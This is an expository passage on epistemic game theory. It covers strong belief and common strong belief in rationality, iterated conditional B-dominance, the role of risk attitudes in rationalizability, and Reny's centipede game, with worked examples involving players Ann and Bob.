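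Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, make the difference more precise by treating what a player plans and what the player does as separate parts of a state. In their version of the game, Ann and Bob choose between a Chopin concert, which Ann prefers, and a Mozart concert. In one state, Bob thinks that Ann plans to stay out, and to choose Mozart if she does go in. When she goes in, he regards this as a slip but still believes that she will follow the rest of her plan, so he also chooses Mozart. In another state, he regards her entry as deliberate and chooses Chopin. Bob cannot tell just from seeing Ann enter whether she meant to, so he needs a further assumption to predict what she will do.

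### Strong belief

Common strong belief in rationality supplies that assumption. A player strongly believes an event E about the opponents if the player gives E probability one at every point of the game that is compatible with E. Let [h] be the event that play reaches h, and let Bᵢ,ₕ(E) be the event that player i gives E probability one at h. For any nonempty E,

SBᵢ(E) = the intersection of Bᵢ,ₕ(E) over all h such that E ∩ [h] is nonempty,

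and SBᵢ(∅) = ∅.

In the small structure, type b₂ strongly believes that Ann is rational, but b₁ does not. Ann's pair (IT, a₂) is rational and leads to In, so entering is consistent with her being rational, but b₁ concludes after In that she is irrational. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he must give IT probability one after In, so his p is 1 and he plays L.

In the variant where Out is worth 4 to Ann, going in is never rational, so strong belief in her rationality does not restrict what Bob believes after In. A definition needs this exception because in some games, including this variant and Reny's centipede game, players can't believe in each other's rationality at every point. The exception is unnecessary in the original outside-option game, where common belief in rationality holds both at the start and after In when Ann is (IT, a₂) and Bob is (L, b₂).

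The exception also means that a player can strongly believe a claim without strongly believing everything it implies. Certainty is different, since a person who is certain that it is raining and cold is also certain that it is raining. Let E be the event that Ann is rational and initially expects R, which together imply that she stays out. Type b₁ strongly believes E, because In contradicts E and he may then abandon it. But he does not strongly believe the weaker claim that Ann is rational, because he abandons that claim after In even though In is compatible with it.

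One therefore has to be careful about adding further layers of belief. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use another game of Reny's to show that a contradiction can arise if we assume that the players strongly believe that everyone is rational, strongly believe that everyone strongly believes this, and so on. After a surprising move, a player might be able to keep either of two beliefs about the opponent but not both.

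They avoid this problem by building each new layer on all the earlier ones. Let SB(E) be the event that every player strongly believes the part of E that concerns the others, and define

CSB(E) = E ∩ SB(E).

Applying this operator repeatedly to RAT gives

- CSB⁰(RAT) = RAT,
- CSB¹(RAT) = RAT ∩ SB(RAT),
- CSBⁿ(RAT) = CSBⁿ⁻¹(RAT) ∩ SB(CSBⁿ⁻¹(RAT)) for every n ≥ 1.

*Rationality and common strong belief in rationality* is the intersection of all these events, each of which is contained in the one before it. The sequence formalizes the hierarchy of increasingly strong hypotheses that Battigalli had used to restate strong rationalizability.

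In a belief-complete structure for the outside-option game, this gives the following strategies:

| Event | Ann's strategies | Bob's strategies |
|---|---|---|
| RAT | O, IT | L, R |
| CSB¹(RAT) | O, IT | L |
| CSB²(RAT) | IT | L |

In the second row, Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational. A belief-complete structure contains types of Ann that expect L, and for them it is rational to go in and play T, so Bob must expect T after In. In the third row, Ann is certain at the start that Bob is rational and that he strongly believes she is rational, so she expects L and goes in. The three rows match the three rounds of ICBD.

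### Why the layers of belief match the rounds of deletion

The match holds in every finite game with known utilities. Let Sⁿ be the set of strategy combinations that survive n rounds of strong rationalizability. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that in any belief-complete type structure, the combinations that occur in CSBⁿ(RAT) are exactly those in Sⁿ⁺¹, for every n ≥ 0. The combinations that occur under rationality and common strong belief in rationality are exactly the strongly rationalizable ones.

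The proof is by induction on n. At n = 0, a strategy survives the first round if some CPS over the opponents' strategies justifies it. Belief-completeness ensures that some type holds this CPS, so the strategy occurs in RAT. The converse follows from the definition of a rational pair.

Suppose that the theorem holds for all orders below n, and take a player at a state in CSBⁿ(RAT). The player's strategy is sequentially rational given the beliefs of the player's type, which strongly believes the events of all lower orders. By the induction hypothesis, the opponents' strategies in those events are the ones that survive rounds 1 to n. Since moves carry information only about strategies, an information set is compatible with one of these events exactly when one of the corresponding strategy combinations reaches it. So at each information set, the player is certain that the opponents' strategies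 have survived as many of the first n rounds as the moves so far allow. This is what strong rationalizability requires for the player's strategy to survive round n + 1.

For the other direction, we start with a strategy that survives round n + 1. Some CPS over the opponents' strategies justifies it and strongly believes the sets that survive rounds 1 to n. This CPS is defined only over strategies, so we attach to each opposing strategy a type that makes it as sophisticated as possible. If a strategy survives exactly m of the first n rounds, with m ≥ 1, the earlier steps of the induction provide a type that puts it in CSBᵐ⁻¹(RAT). A strategy that does not survive the first round can have any type. This gives a CPS over strategies and types, and by belief-completeness some type of the player holds it. That type strongly believes all the events of lower order, so the strategy occurs in CSBⁿ(RAT).

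In the outside-option game, for example, a CPS that assigns probability 1 to IT justifies L. IT is rational for a type of Ann that is certain of L. A type of Bob that is always certain of this strategy-type pair strongly believes that Ann is rational, so L occurs in CSB¹(RAT).

This argument covers any finite number of layers. A strategy that survives every round has a suitable type for each order n, but we still need a single type that works for all orders at once. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use compact sets of types and show that the events in the sequence are closed. For a given surviving combination of strategies, the suitable combinations of types form a shrinking sequence of nonempty closed sets. By compactness, these sets share a point, which gives the required types.

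### When only the rankings are known

Guarino extends the theorem to ICBD by redefining the event that a player is rational. The pair (sᵢ, tᵢ) counts as rational if some utility function consistent with player i's ranking makes sᵢ sequentially rational given tᵢ's beliefs. The types, strong belief and the operator CSB stay the same. Rationality in this wider sense, together with common strong belief in it, should then give exactly the ICBD strategies in a belief-complete structure. Guarino only sketches this argument, noting that Börgers' procedure for one-shot games needs the same change.

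One step needs more than a change of definition. The compactness argument no longer applies directly, because the new rationality event need not be closed. In the outside-option game, IT is rational in the wider sense if Ann gives L any positive probability, because she might value z2 highly enough to take the gamble. It is not rational if she gives L probability zero. A sequence of beliefs that justify IT can therefore converge to a belief that does not.

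Another of Guarino's results fills this gap by showing that each player has a single utility function, consistent with their ranking, such that strong rationalizability with these functions gives the same strategies as ICBD in every round. If we fix these functions, the original theorem applies and provides types that work for all orders at once. A player who is rational in the narrow sense, for the fixed function, is also rational in the wider sense. The two rationality events contain the same strategies, so they are compatible with the same points of the game. Strong belief in the narrow event therefore implies strong belief in the wide one. The same reasoning works at each later order, so every ICBD strategy occurs under rationality and common strong belief in the wider sense. No other strategy does, because the first half of the induction still works with the new definition.

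### What happens if some beliefs are missing

The main objection to this foundation is that belief-completeness requires players to take every conceivable belief of their opponents into account, whereas people who share a culture often rule out some beliefs from the outset. Ruling out beliefs can change the prediction. If we remove a₂ and b₂ from the small structure, Ann's only type is certain of R and is rational only if she stays out. Playing In is then incompatible with her rationality, so b₁ now strongly believes that she is rational, even though he expects D after In. Rationality and common strong belief in rationality now hold with O and R, and the outcome is Out.

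*Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) describes a social custom that has this effect. In its example, Bob has the outside option and everyone takes "lady's choice" for granted, so Bob is certain that Ann will try for her favourite outcome. Here Ann has the outside option, so the custom would be that Bob gets his way. Every type of Ann is certain that Bob will play R, and both players take this for granted at every point, but beliefs are otherwise unrestricted. A rational Ann stays out. If she goes in, Bob cannot explain it as a rational choice, so he may expect either T or D. The remaining strategies are O for Ann and both L and R for Bob.

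Battigalli and Friedenberg identify all the predictions that can arise in this way. For two players, a set Q_a × Q_b is an *extensive-form best response set* if every strategy s in Q_a has a CPS such that

- s is sequentially rational given the CPS;
- the CPS strongly believes Q_b;
- every other strategy that is sequentially rational given the CPS also belongs to Q_a;

and the same holds with the players exchanged. They prove that the strategies compatible with rationality and common strong belief in rationality always form such a set, whatever the type structure. Conversely, every nonempty set of this kind is the prediction for some type structure. To construct one, they use the strategies in the set as the types and give each of them the CPS that justifies it.

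The outside-option game has three nonempty sets of this kind: {O} × {L, R}, {O} × {R} and {IT} × {L}. None contains both O and IT. If a set contains IT, Bob must be certain of IT after In, so he plays L. Ann must then be certain of L, so IT is her only best choice.

The third condition is needed because a belief that justifies one strategy may justify others equally well. Battigalli and Friedenberg give a game with a larger second stage, in which Ann stays out only if she assigns probability one half to each of Bob's choices Left and Center. With this belief, two ways of entering are as good for her as staying out. Bob must therefore take both into account when he sees her enter, and Center is then his only best reply. But if Ann knows this, she can't assign probability one half to Left. Staying out passes the first two conditions but is not compatible with common strong belief in rationality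 in any type structure.

The set can also be empty. If every type of Bob were certain at the start that Ann would play ID, none of them could believe that she is rational, so no state would satisfy the assumptions.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi reply that a small type structure contains assumptions about the players that are easy to overlook, and that a belief-complete structure avoids them. They do not claim that a belief-complete structure suits every situation. Their theorem is meant to let users judge whether the assumptions are plausible in a particular case, and they say it should not be read as "unqualified support" for strong rationalizability.

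This reply seems right, but it limits what ICBD can predict. The result (IT, L) applies to players who share no relevant custom. If the custom is that Bob gets his way, Ann stays out, although both players reason by forward induction as before. An analyst who knows of such a custom can model it explicitly with *directed rationalizability*, which runs the rounds of strong rationalizability but allows only certain beliefs about strategies. Battigalli and Friedenberg show that this procedure can yield any extensive-form best response set, given suitable restrictions on these beliefs. But the right restrictions can't always be read from a type structure, because the structure may also limit what players believe about each other's beliefs.

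### Does it matter how players revise their beliefs?

The theorem also assumes that beliefs form a CPS, and the prediction could depend on this assumption. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, compare it with a weaker rule and a stronger one. The weaker rule, *forward consistency*, requires Bayes' rule only between an information set and those that follow it. A CPS also requires players to hold the same beliefs about their opponents whenever they have the same information about them, whatever they themselves have done. The stronger rule, *complete consistency*, requires players to revise their beliefs as if they had a belief conditional on each nonempty set of opponents' strategies, including sets that no move could reveal.

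In one game, Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses to quit or continue. If Joe continues, Isa moves again, and Joe may then get another move. Suppose Isa is initially certain that Joe will quit, but he continues. She learns the same thing about him whether she chose Left or Right. Forward consistency still allows her to expect different behaviour from him in the two cases, while a conditional probability system (CPS) does not.

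This difference does not affect which strategies are rational. If Isa's strategy is to go Right, it only has to be optimal at the start and at the later points it can reach, so what she would have believed after going Left is irrelevant. Replacing that belief with the one she holds after going Right therefore gives a CPS that justifies the same strategy.

The general proof uses the same idea. If a single strategy allows two information sets and neither comes before the other, they reveal incompatible information about the opponents. Battigalli and colleagues prove that beliefs at information sets arranged in this way can be extended to completely consistent ones without losing strong belief in any of the strategy sets that survived earlier rounds. So all three rules lead to the same strongly rationalizable strategies. The extension leaves the player's utility function unchanged, so the argument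 also covers Guarino's ordinal version.

In the outside-option game, the three rules even allow the same beliefs. Ann has learned nothing about Bob when she makes her second choice, and Bob can learn only that Ann has gone in.

Battigalli and colleagues interpret forward consistency as a rule for players who don't consider in advance what they would believe after a surprise. On this reading, strong rationalizability does not require players to foresee all changes in their own beliefs. They argue that the result extends to the procedures for initial common belief in rationality and for Perea's kind of backward reasoning. But the result may fail when a custom restricts the players' beliefs, and the choice of revision rule can then affect the prediction.

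## A game in which attitudes to risk matter

In the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, ICBD gave the same prediction however much risk Ann was willing to accept. Attitudes to risk matter if she also has a safe choice after going in, as in this game from Guarino. Ann again chooses between Out and In. After In, she picks T, M or D while Bob picks L or R. The first number in each cell is Ann's utility and the second is Bob's.

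| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **O** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **IT** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **IM** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **ID** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

T and M are gambles on what Bob will do. T gives Ann her best outcome if he plays L and her worst if he plays R, and M does the reverse. D gives her the middle outcome either way. Bob prefers L if Ann has chosen T or M, and R if she has chosen D.

### Two procedures, two predictions

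If the numbers only rank the outcomes, ICBD deletes O in the first round, because ID is better for Ann whatever Bob does. It deletes nothing else. T survives because it is best against L, and M because it is best against R. D survives because no strategy weakly dominates it when Ann considers both L and R possible. T is worse than D against R, and M is worse than D against L. Bob's strategy L survives because it is best against T, and R because it is best against D.

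Now suppose that the numbers are cardinal utilities and that both players know them. Iterated conditional dominance then deletes D as well as O in the first round. If Ann plays T with probability α and M otherwise, she expects 3α against L and 3(1 − α) against R. Both are more than 1 whenever α is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, α = 1/2 gives her 1.5 in either case.

Bob would choose R only if he thought D likely enough. Once D is deleted, L is better for him against both of Ann's remaining strategies, so R is deleted too. Ann then expects L, which makes T worth 3 to her and M worth 0, so M is deleted.

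| After round | Left by ICBD | Left by iterated conditional dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IT, IM, ID; L, R | IT, IM; L, R |
| 2 | no change | IT, IM; L |
| 3 | no change | IT; L |

### What the middle outcome is worth

We can see where the disagreement comes from by setting Ann's utility at 0 for her worst outcome, 1 for her best, and v for the middle one. Her ranking implies only that v is between 0 and 1. The utilities 3, 1 and 0 correspond to v = 1/3.

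If Ann gives L probability p, then T is worth p, M is worth 1 − p and D is worth v. So D is a best reply exactly when v is at least as large as both p and 1 − p. The larger of p and 1 − p is never below 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when Ann thinks L and R are equally likely. If v is below 1/2, then, no belief justifies D. If v is at least 1/2, D is a best reply to every p from 1 − v to v, including 1/2.

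When utilities are known, iterated conditional dominance leaves only IT and L if v is below 1/2. If v is 1/2 or more, it deletes only O and gives the same result as ICBD.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) work through the same pattern of payoffs with sums of money in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*. Suppose the three outcomes pay Ann $3, $1 and nothing, and her utility for c dollars is c^(1/θ). She is risk neutral if θ is 1 and more risk averse as θ increases. The value of v is (1/3)^(1/θ), which reaches 1/2 when θ is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If her utility is the square root of the money, θ is 2 and v is about 0.58, so D is a best reply whenever she assigns L a probability between 0.42 and 0.58.

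However risk-averse Ann is, either gamble is rational if she is certain it will pay off. But risk aversion narrows the range of beliefs that support each gamble. A risk-neutral Ann can rationally choose T if she thinks L is at least as likely as R, but with the square-root utility she must assign L a probability of at least 0.58.

ICBD also leaves M and R in the game, although v directly affects only whether Ann would choose D. Suppose Ann is risk neutral, so she would never play D. If Bob doesn't know this, he may expect D and respond with R. Ann may foresee that response, in which case M is her best choice. If Bob knows that v is 1/3, he has no reason to play R, and Ann has no reason to play M. ICBD's prediction is therefore less precise partly because the players lack information about each other, and not only because an outside observer lacks information about them.

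### A theorem for one-shot games

D survives ICBD because some utility function that fits Ann's ranking makes it a best reply to some belief. Börgers proved that in a finite one-shot game, a strategy is not B-dominated if and only if some utility function that fits the player's ranking makes it a best reply to some belief.

We have already seen that a B-dominated strategy is never a best reply. For the converse, we have to find a utility function and a belief for every strategy that is not B-dominated. Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, use a utility function that makes this easy. Give the worst outcome rank 1, the next worst rank 2 and so on, with tied outcomes sharing a rank. If n(z) is the rank of outcome z, let

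u(z) = −K^(−n(z)),

where K is at least 2 and at least as large as the number of combinations of strategies that the opponents have. All the utilities are negative, and each step up the ranking adds much less than the step before, so a player with this function is very risk averse.

If a strategy s is not B-dominated, there is a set Q of the opponents' strategies on which no strategy weakly dominates s. Suppose the player assigns each q in Q a probability proportional to K^m, where m is the rank of the outcome that s produces against q. The player then thinks the cases in which s does well are the most likely.

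Leaving out the common factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, each q now contributes K^m × (−K^(−m)) = −1 to the expected utility of s. We can compare this with what another strategy t contributes:

- If t produces an equally good outcome against q, it also contributes −1.
- If t produces a better outcome, its contribution is still below 0, so it gains less than 1 on s.
- If t produces a worse outcome, it contributes −K or less, so it loses at least K − 1.

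If t is worse than s against at least one q, it can be better against at most K − 1 others, and its gains there can't make up for the loss. If t is not worse against any q, it must tie with s against all of them, since otherwise it would weakly dominate s on Q. In both cases s is at least as good as t, so s is a best reply.

In Ann's game, Bob has two strategies, so we can take K = 2. Ann's worst, middle and best outcomes have utilities −1/2, −1/4 and −1/8. D produces the middle outcome against both L and R, so the construction makes L and R equally likely. D then has an expected utility of −1/4, while T and M each have −5/16. Rescaling the utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives v = 2/3.

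### One utility function and one system of beliefs

Guarino's Theorem 1 extends this result to games with stages. It states that a strategy is sequentially rational for some CPS and some utility function that fits the player's ranking if and only if it is not conditionally B-dominated.

Applying the one-shot theorem separately at each information set does not prove this, because it could give Ann a different utility function for each move, or beliefs that violate the chain rule.

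The utility function above solves the first problem. It depends only on how the player ranks the outcomes of the whole game and on how many strategy combinations the opponents have, so the same function works at every information set. For the chain rule, we can reuse the argument for games with known utilities, which holds for any fixed utility function. We start with a separate belief for each information set, then replace each belief with the Bayesian update of the earlier one unless the earlier one gave that information set probability zero, and the strategy remains optimal under the new beliefs.

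A small game shows why the theorem must allow players to form new beliefs after a surprise. Ann can stay out and get 2, or go in. If she goes in, Bob can play L, which ends the game and gives her 2, or R, after which she chooses between 1 and 0. Consider the plan of going in and taking 1 if Bob plays R. If Ann is certain that Bob will play L, this plan is as good as staying out. If he plays R instead, taking 1 is better than taking 0. The plan is therefore sequentially rational.

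However, if Ann gave R any positive probability at the start, staying out would be better. So no single belief that gives both L and R positive probability can justify the plan. Guarino's proof merges the sets Q from different information sets into one such belief, but this step fails in this game. The theorem still holds, because the argument with separate beliefs does not use it.

### Comparing the procedures round by round

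For games with known utilities, Shimoji and Watson proved that k rounds of iterated conditional dominance leave exactly the same strategies as k rounds of strong rationalizability, for every k. Comparing ICBD with iterated conditional dominance therefore also compares it with strong rationalizability. Ann's game with v equal to 1/3 illustrates the equivalence. No belief makes D optimal for Ann, so after In, Bob must be certain that she has chosen T or M, and he plays L. Ann is then certain that Bob will play L, so she plays T.

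Let Uᵢ(R) again be the strategies of player i that survive one round of ICBD from a restriction R, and let Mᵢ(R)[u] be those that survive one round of iterated conditional dominance if the player's utility function is u. For every u that fits the ranking,

Mᵢ(R)[u] ⊆ Uᵢ(R).

If a strategy s survives the cardinal round, no mixture strictly dominates it at any information set where the procedure tests it. By Pearce's result, s is then a best reply to some belief at each of these information sets. No strategy can weakly dominate s on the set of cases to which this belief gives positive probability. Hence s is not B-dominated at any of these information sets, and it survives the ordinal round too.

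Guarino also proved that the ordinal round keeps exactly what the cardinal round keeps for at least one utility function u that fits the ranking, so Uᵢ(R) is the union of the sets Mᵢ(R)[u] over all such u. In the first round of Ann's game, IT and IM survive for every v, and ID also survives when v is at least 1/2.

One utility function for each player is enough. With the function −K^(−n(z)), every strategy that survives the ordinal round is a best reply to some belief at each information set where the procedure tests it, so no mixture strictly dominates it. The two rounds therefore keep the same strategies from any given restriction, and if both procedures start from the full game, they keep the same strategies in every round. Guarino derives this result from Gafarov and Salcedo, who assume that players are never indifferent between outcomes. The argument with ranks works without this assumption.

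Gafarov and Salcedo also worked out how risk averse a player has to be for pure and mixed dominance to coincide. They define the *timidity* of an outcome as the drop in utility from that outcome to the next worse one, divided by the gap between that outcome and the best one. Pure and mixed dominance coincide if timidity is always at least k − 1, where k is the smaller of the number of the player's actions and the number of cases. Ann's game has two cases, L and R, so k is 2. The timidity of her middle outcome is v/(1 − v), which is at least 1 exactly when v is at least 1/2.

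The risk aversion sufficient to guarantee this increases without limit as games get larger. Suppose a player faces ten possible strategies, ranks the outcomes in three levels and has the utility function above with K = 10, so that v is 10/11. This player would prefer the middle outcome for certain to a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. Few people are likely to be so cautious, so the single-utility result is best read as a mathematical link between the procedures rather than a description of players.

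Ordinary risk aversion may still be enough in many games. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, simulated one-shot games with random payoffs, using a level of risk aversion that Fudenberg and Liang estimated in 2019. Pure and mixed dominance were about equally likely to leave a single prediction after repeated deletion, and left about the same average number of actions for one of the players. They also took nearly the same number of rounds.

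### When more risk aversion removes strategies

Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, studied how predictions for one-shot games change when the players' rankings stay fixed but their attitudes to risk vary. The set of rationalizable strategies always grows as players become more risk averse and shrinks as they become more risk loving. It reaches an upper bound under extreme risk aversion and a lower bound when players are extremely risk loving, and Weinstein showed how to find both bounds by elimination. Battigalli and colleagues independently proved the result for risk aversion, including for games with infinitely many actions.

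This is because mixtures add risk. If a mixture strictly dominates a strategy for a risk-averse player, it also does so for a less risk-averse one. The more risk-averse player therefore has at least as many undominated strategies. When more strategies remain for each player, more beliefs are possible in the next round, and these can justify more strategies.

*The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) shows which changes in payoffs preserve every undominated strategy in every finite problem. If mixed strategies can dominate, the only such changes are increasing, concave transformations, which may differ across the opponents' strategies, and degenerate changes that make payoffs constant. Increasing risk aversion is thus essentially the only kind of change that always preserves undominated strategies. If only pure strategies can dominate, as when we know only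 how a player ranks outcomes, the transformation need not be concave.

The growth that Weinstein found in one-shot games does not carry over to strong rationalizability in games with stages. Suppose Ann can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet. If she bets, Bob picks heads or tails without knowing which she bet on. Ann gets her best outcome if her bet matches Bob's pick and her worst if it doesn't, and Bob wants them to differ. If she declines, she gets a prize worth v, which she can keep or throw away, and throwing it away gives her the worst outcome. Bob sees that she has declined and, before she acts, guesses whether she will keep the prize. He wants to guess correctly.

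If both players know that v is below 1/2, a mixture of the two bets strictly dominates declining. If Ann declines, Bob cannot explain her choice as rational, so he may guess that she will throw the prize away. If they know that v is at least 1/2, declining and keeping the prize is rational, so Bob must guess that she will keep it. A more risk-averse Ann therefore has one more rationalizable strategy, but Bob has fewer, because he can explain declining as a rational choice.

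ICBD also requires Bob to guess that Ann will keep the prize, because declining is rational for some utility functions that fit her ranking. It therefore deletes some plans for Bob that strong rationalizability allows when the players know that v is 1/3. From the same starting point, one round of the cardinal procedure never keeps more strategies than one round of the ordinal procedure, but over several rounds the cardinal procedure can end with strategies that ICBD has deleted.

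### What choices can reveal

Guarino presents these results as a contribution to *revealed preference*, the study of what an observer can infer from people's choices. Here the observer knows how the players rank the outcomes and sees what they do, but does not know their attitudes to risk or their beliefs. By Theorem 1, a player's strategy is consistent with sequential rationality if and only if it is not conditionally B-dominated.

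An experimenter could use this test without measuring the subjects' attitudes to risk, but would have to know their whole strategies. A single play of the game shows only the moves the players made. Guarino therefore has in mind experiments that use the *strategy method*, in which subjects state in advance what they would do at every point they might reach.

In Ann's game, staying out would show that she is irrational, but choosing T, M or D would not. If she is rational and chooses D, an observer can infer that v is at least 1/2 and that she was not certain what Bob would do. If she is rational and chooses T, the observer can infer only that she thought L at least as likely as R and gave L a probability of at least v. T is consistent with every attitude to risk, because she may have been certain of L.

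ICBD also takes into account the players' beliefs about each other's rationality. If every player's strategy survives ICBD, there are utility functions that fit the rankings and make all these strategies strongly rationalizable. This does not prove that the players used forward induction, because the strategies might also be consistent with other ways of reasoning.

A plan that does not survive ICBD can still be strongly rationalizable. In the betting game, ICBD eliminates a plan in which Bob guesses that Ann will throw the prize away, but the plan is strongly rationalizable if both players know that v is 1/3. Such a plan is evidence against forward induction only if the observer assumes that the players know no more than each other's rankings. Guarino states the link between ICBD and strong rationalizability as an equivalence, which is correct for the particular utility functions that reproduce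 ICBD but not for every utility function that fits the rankings.

It is also unclear how far a successful test would support expected utility. Guarino discusses Lo's 2000 result on Leonard Savage's axiom of *eventwise monotonicity*. In the finite setting, this axiom requires a person to prefer one act to another if it is never worse and is better in some case that the person considers possible. Lo showed that an observer can't distinguish people who satisfy only this axiom from people who maximise expected utility. A single choice in a one-shot game therefore cannot show that a player weighs outcomes by probabilities.

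For games with stages, Guarino argues that one also needs Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that a choice between two acts should not depend on cases in which both have the same result. The principle connects a player's preferences at the start with their preferences later, when some cases can no longer occur.

People who violate monotonicity can fail the test even though they follow a definite rule. In an example adapted from Battigalli and colleagues, Ann has another choice after In, called H, which is worth 1 against L and 2 against R. D is now B-dominated, because T is better than D if she is sure of L, M is better if she is sure of R, and H weakly dominates D if she considers both possible. But suppose that Ann considers both possible and judges each strategy by its worst possible outcome. D and H both guarantee her 1, while T and M might give her 0, so she could choose D,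 which the observer would classify as irrational.

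## Reny's centipede game: same outcome as backward induction, different plans

In the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, Ann and Bob at one point had to choose without seeing each other's choice. A game has *perfect information* if players always move one at a time and see every earlier move. Such games can also be solved by backward induction, a much older method than ICBD. It starts with the last moves, works out what each mover would choose there, and uses the answers to solve the moves before. Backward induction ignores how play reached a point, whereas under ICBD, players consider why their opponents moved as they did. In a four-move game that Philip Reny published in 1992, the two methods agree on how the game ends but not on what Bob plans to do.

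Ann chooses either A, which ends the game with 3 for her and 0 for Bob, or B. After B, Bob chooses either C, which ends the game with 1 for Ann and 2 for him, or D. After D, Ann chooses either E, which ends the game with 2 for her and 1 for Bob, or F. After F, Bob ends the game with either G, which gives Ann 0 and him 3, or H, which gives Ann 4 and him 0. Games of this shape are called centipede games because their trees look like centipedes.

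| | DG | DH | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **BE** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **BF** | 0, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

### Two solutions

Backward induction begins with Bob's last move, where he would choose G, which gives him 3, over H, which gives him 0. One move earlier, Ann would therefore choose E, which gives her 2, over F, which would give her 0. Before that, Bob would choose C, which gives him 2, over D, which would give him 1. At the start, Ann chooses A, which gives her 3, over B, which would give her 1. Bob plans to choose C but never has to carry out that plan.

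ICBD needs two rounds. In the first, it deletes BE, because BE never gives Ann more than 2 and A always gives her 3. BF survives because it is her best plan against DH. When Bob makes his first move, Ann has already played B, so he only has to consider BE and BF. C gives him 2 against both, while DH gives him 1 against BE and 0 against BF, so DH is also deleted. C is his best plan against BE and DG is his best plan against BF, so both survive.

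The second round starts with Ann's plans A and BF and Bob's plans C and DG. BF now gives Ann 1 or 0, so A strictly dominates it. At his first move, Bob can now expect only BF from Ann. Against BF, DG gives him 3 and C gives him 2, so ICBD deletes C in the same round, leaving only A and DG.

Guarino's walk-through of the game deletes C in a third round. But BF has already been deleted by then, so none of Ann's remaining plans reaches Bob's first move, and the definition has no test that could delete C. Battigalli lists the same two rounds as above for strong rationalizability with known utilities.

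Deleting weakly dominated strategies from the full table takes the same two rounds. In the first round, C weakly dominates DH. In the second, DG weakly dominates C because it ties with C against A and does better against BF.

### Why Bob's plan changes

C is Bob's best reply if he expects Ann to choose E at her second move, and DG is his best reply if he expects F. Backward induction predicts E, because Bob would answer F with G, which gives Ann nothing. Under ICBD, Bob also takes into account that Ann turned down 3 at her first move. She could get at most 2 by planning E, so her move makes sense only if she plans F and hopes that Bob will choose H, which would give her 4. Bob therefore expects F and plans to play D and then G, not H.

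If the numbers are utilities and Bob assigns probability q to F, DG gives him an expected utility of 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is more than the 2 he gets from C whenever q is above 1/2. Under backward induction q is 0, and under ICBD it is 1.

Ann's predictions also differ. Under backward induction she expects Bob to answer B with C, which would give her 1. Under ICBD she expects D followed by G, which would give her at most 2. She prefers A either way, so the observed play is the same under both theories. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask Bob what he would do if Ann played B, as in the strategy method.

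### How common belief in rationality breaks down

Common belief in rationality also cannot hold at Bob's first move. Suppose Ann has played B. If Bob still thinks she is rational, he must think that her plan is BF and that she gives DH positive probability, since A is better than BF against Bob's other plans. If the payoffs are utilities, this probability must be at least 2/3. But DH is irrational, because it ends with Bob taking 0 when he could have 3. So if Ann is rational, she is not certain that Bob is rational.

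Ann learns nothing about Bob from her own move, so her belief about him is the same before and after she plays B. After B, Bob can therefore believe that she is rational, or that she is certain of his rationality, but not both. Common belief in rationality requires both, so it can hold at the start of the game but not after B.

Reny used this kind of breakdown to question the usual justification of backward induction, that it follows from common belief in rationality. The argument for C depends on what Bob would think after B. It assumes he would still believe that Ann is rational and that she believes he is, although her move has shown that at least one of these is false.

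Other games have the same problem. Battigalli and Siniscalchi drew on Reny's results to consider all the points in a game that rational players could reach and where the mover has no dominant action. In generic games of perfect information, where payoffs have no coincidental ties, common belief in rationality can hold at all these points only if they all lie on the backward-induction path. In Reny's game, Bob's first move and Ann's second are both such points, and neither is on that path.

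A defender of backward induction can reply that Bob need not explain B. Under Perea's common belief in future rationality, he can treat B as a mistake and still expect Ann to choose sensibly from then on. He then expects her to anticipate G and choose E, so he plays C.

Under strong belief, the answer is different. Bob starts with the hypothesis that Ann is rational and strongly believes that he is rational. If she plays B, which refutes this hypothesis, he falls back on the strongest earlier one consistent with her move, that she is rational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe this as attributing to her the highest degree of strategic sophistication that her moves allow. Her plan BF is unsophisticated but is a best reply to some belief, whereas BE is not a best reply to any.

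Battigalli and Siniscalchi use this game to show why each layer of strong belief has to build on the earlier ones. If Bob strongly believed "Ann is rational" and, separately, "Ann strongly believes that I am rational", he would have to keep both beliefs after B because each alone is compatible with B, even though the two together rule it out.

As in the outside-option game, C is sensible for Bob if he thinks the unexpected move was a slip, and DG is sensible if he thinks it was deliberate.

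### What belief at the start alone implies

Bob could also hold no firm view about Ann's rationality after B. Under initial common belief in rationality, Ann is certain at the start that Bob is rational, so she rules out DH and plays A. Bob is certain that she will play A. If she plays B instead, he may expect either E or F, so both C and DG are possible.

| What the players assume | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
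| Common belief in rationality at the start only | A | C or DG |
| Common belief in future rationality | A | C |
| Common strong belief in rationality | A | DG |

Belief at the start is enough to predict the ending in this game, but not in some others. Battigalli and Siniscalchi compare Reny's game with an ordinary centipede game, which has the same tree but gives the players (1, 0) after A, (0, 2) after C, (3, 1) after E, (2, 4) after G and (5, 3) after H. Backward induction again predicts A, with C as Bob's plan.

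Suppose Bob is initially certain that Ann will play A. If Ann plays B, he may conclude that she is irrational and give F a probability of at least 1/3, which makes DG a best reply. If Ann foresees this, she plays B and then E, and gets 3 instead of 1. Both players are rational, and common belief in rationality holds at the start, yet the game goes on to the third move.

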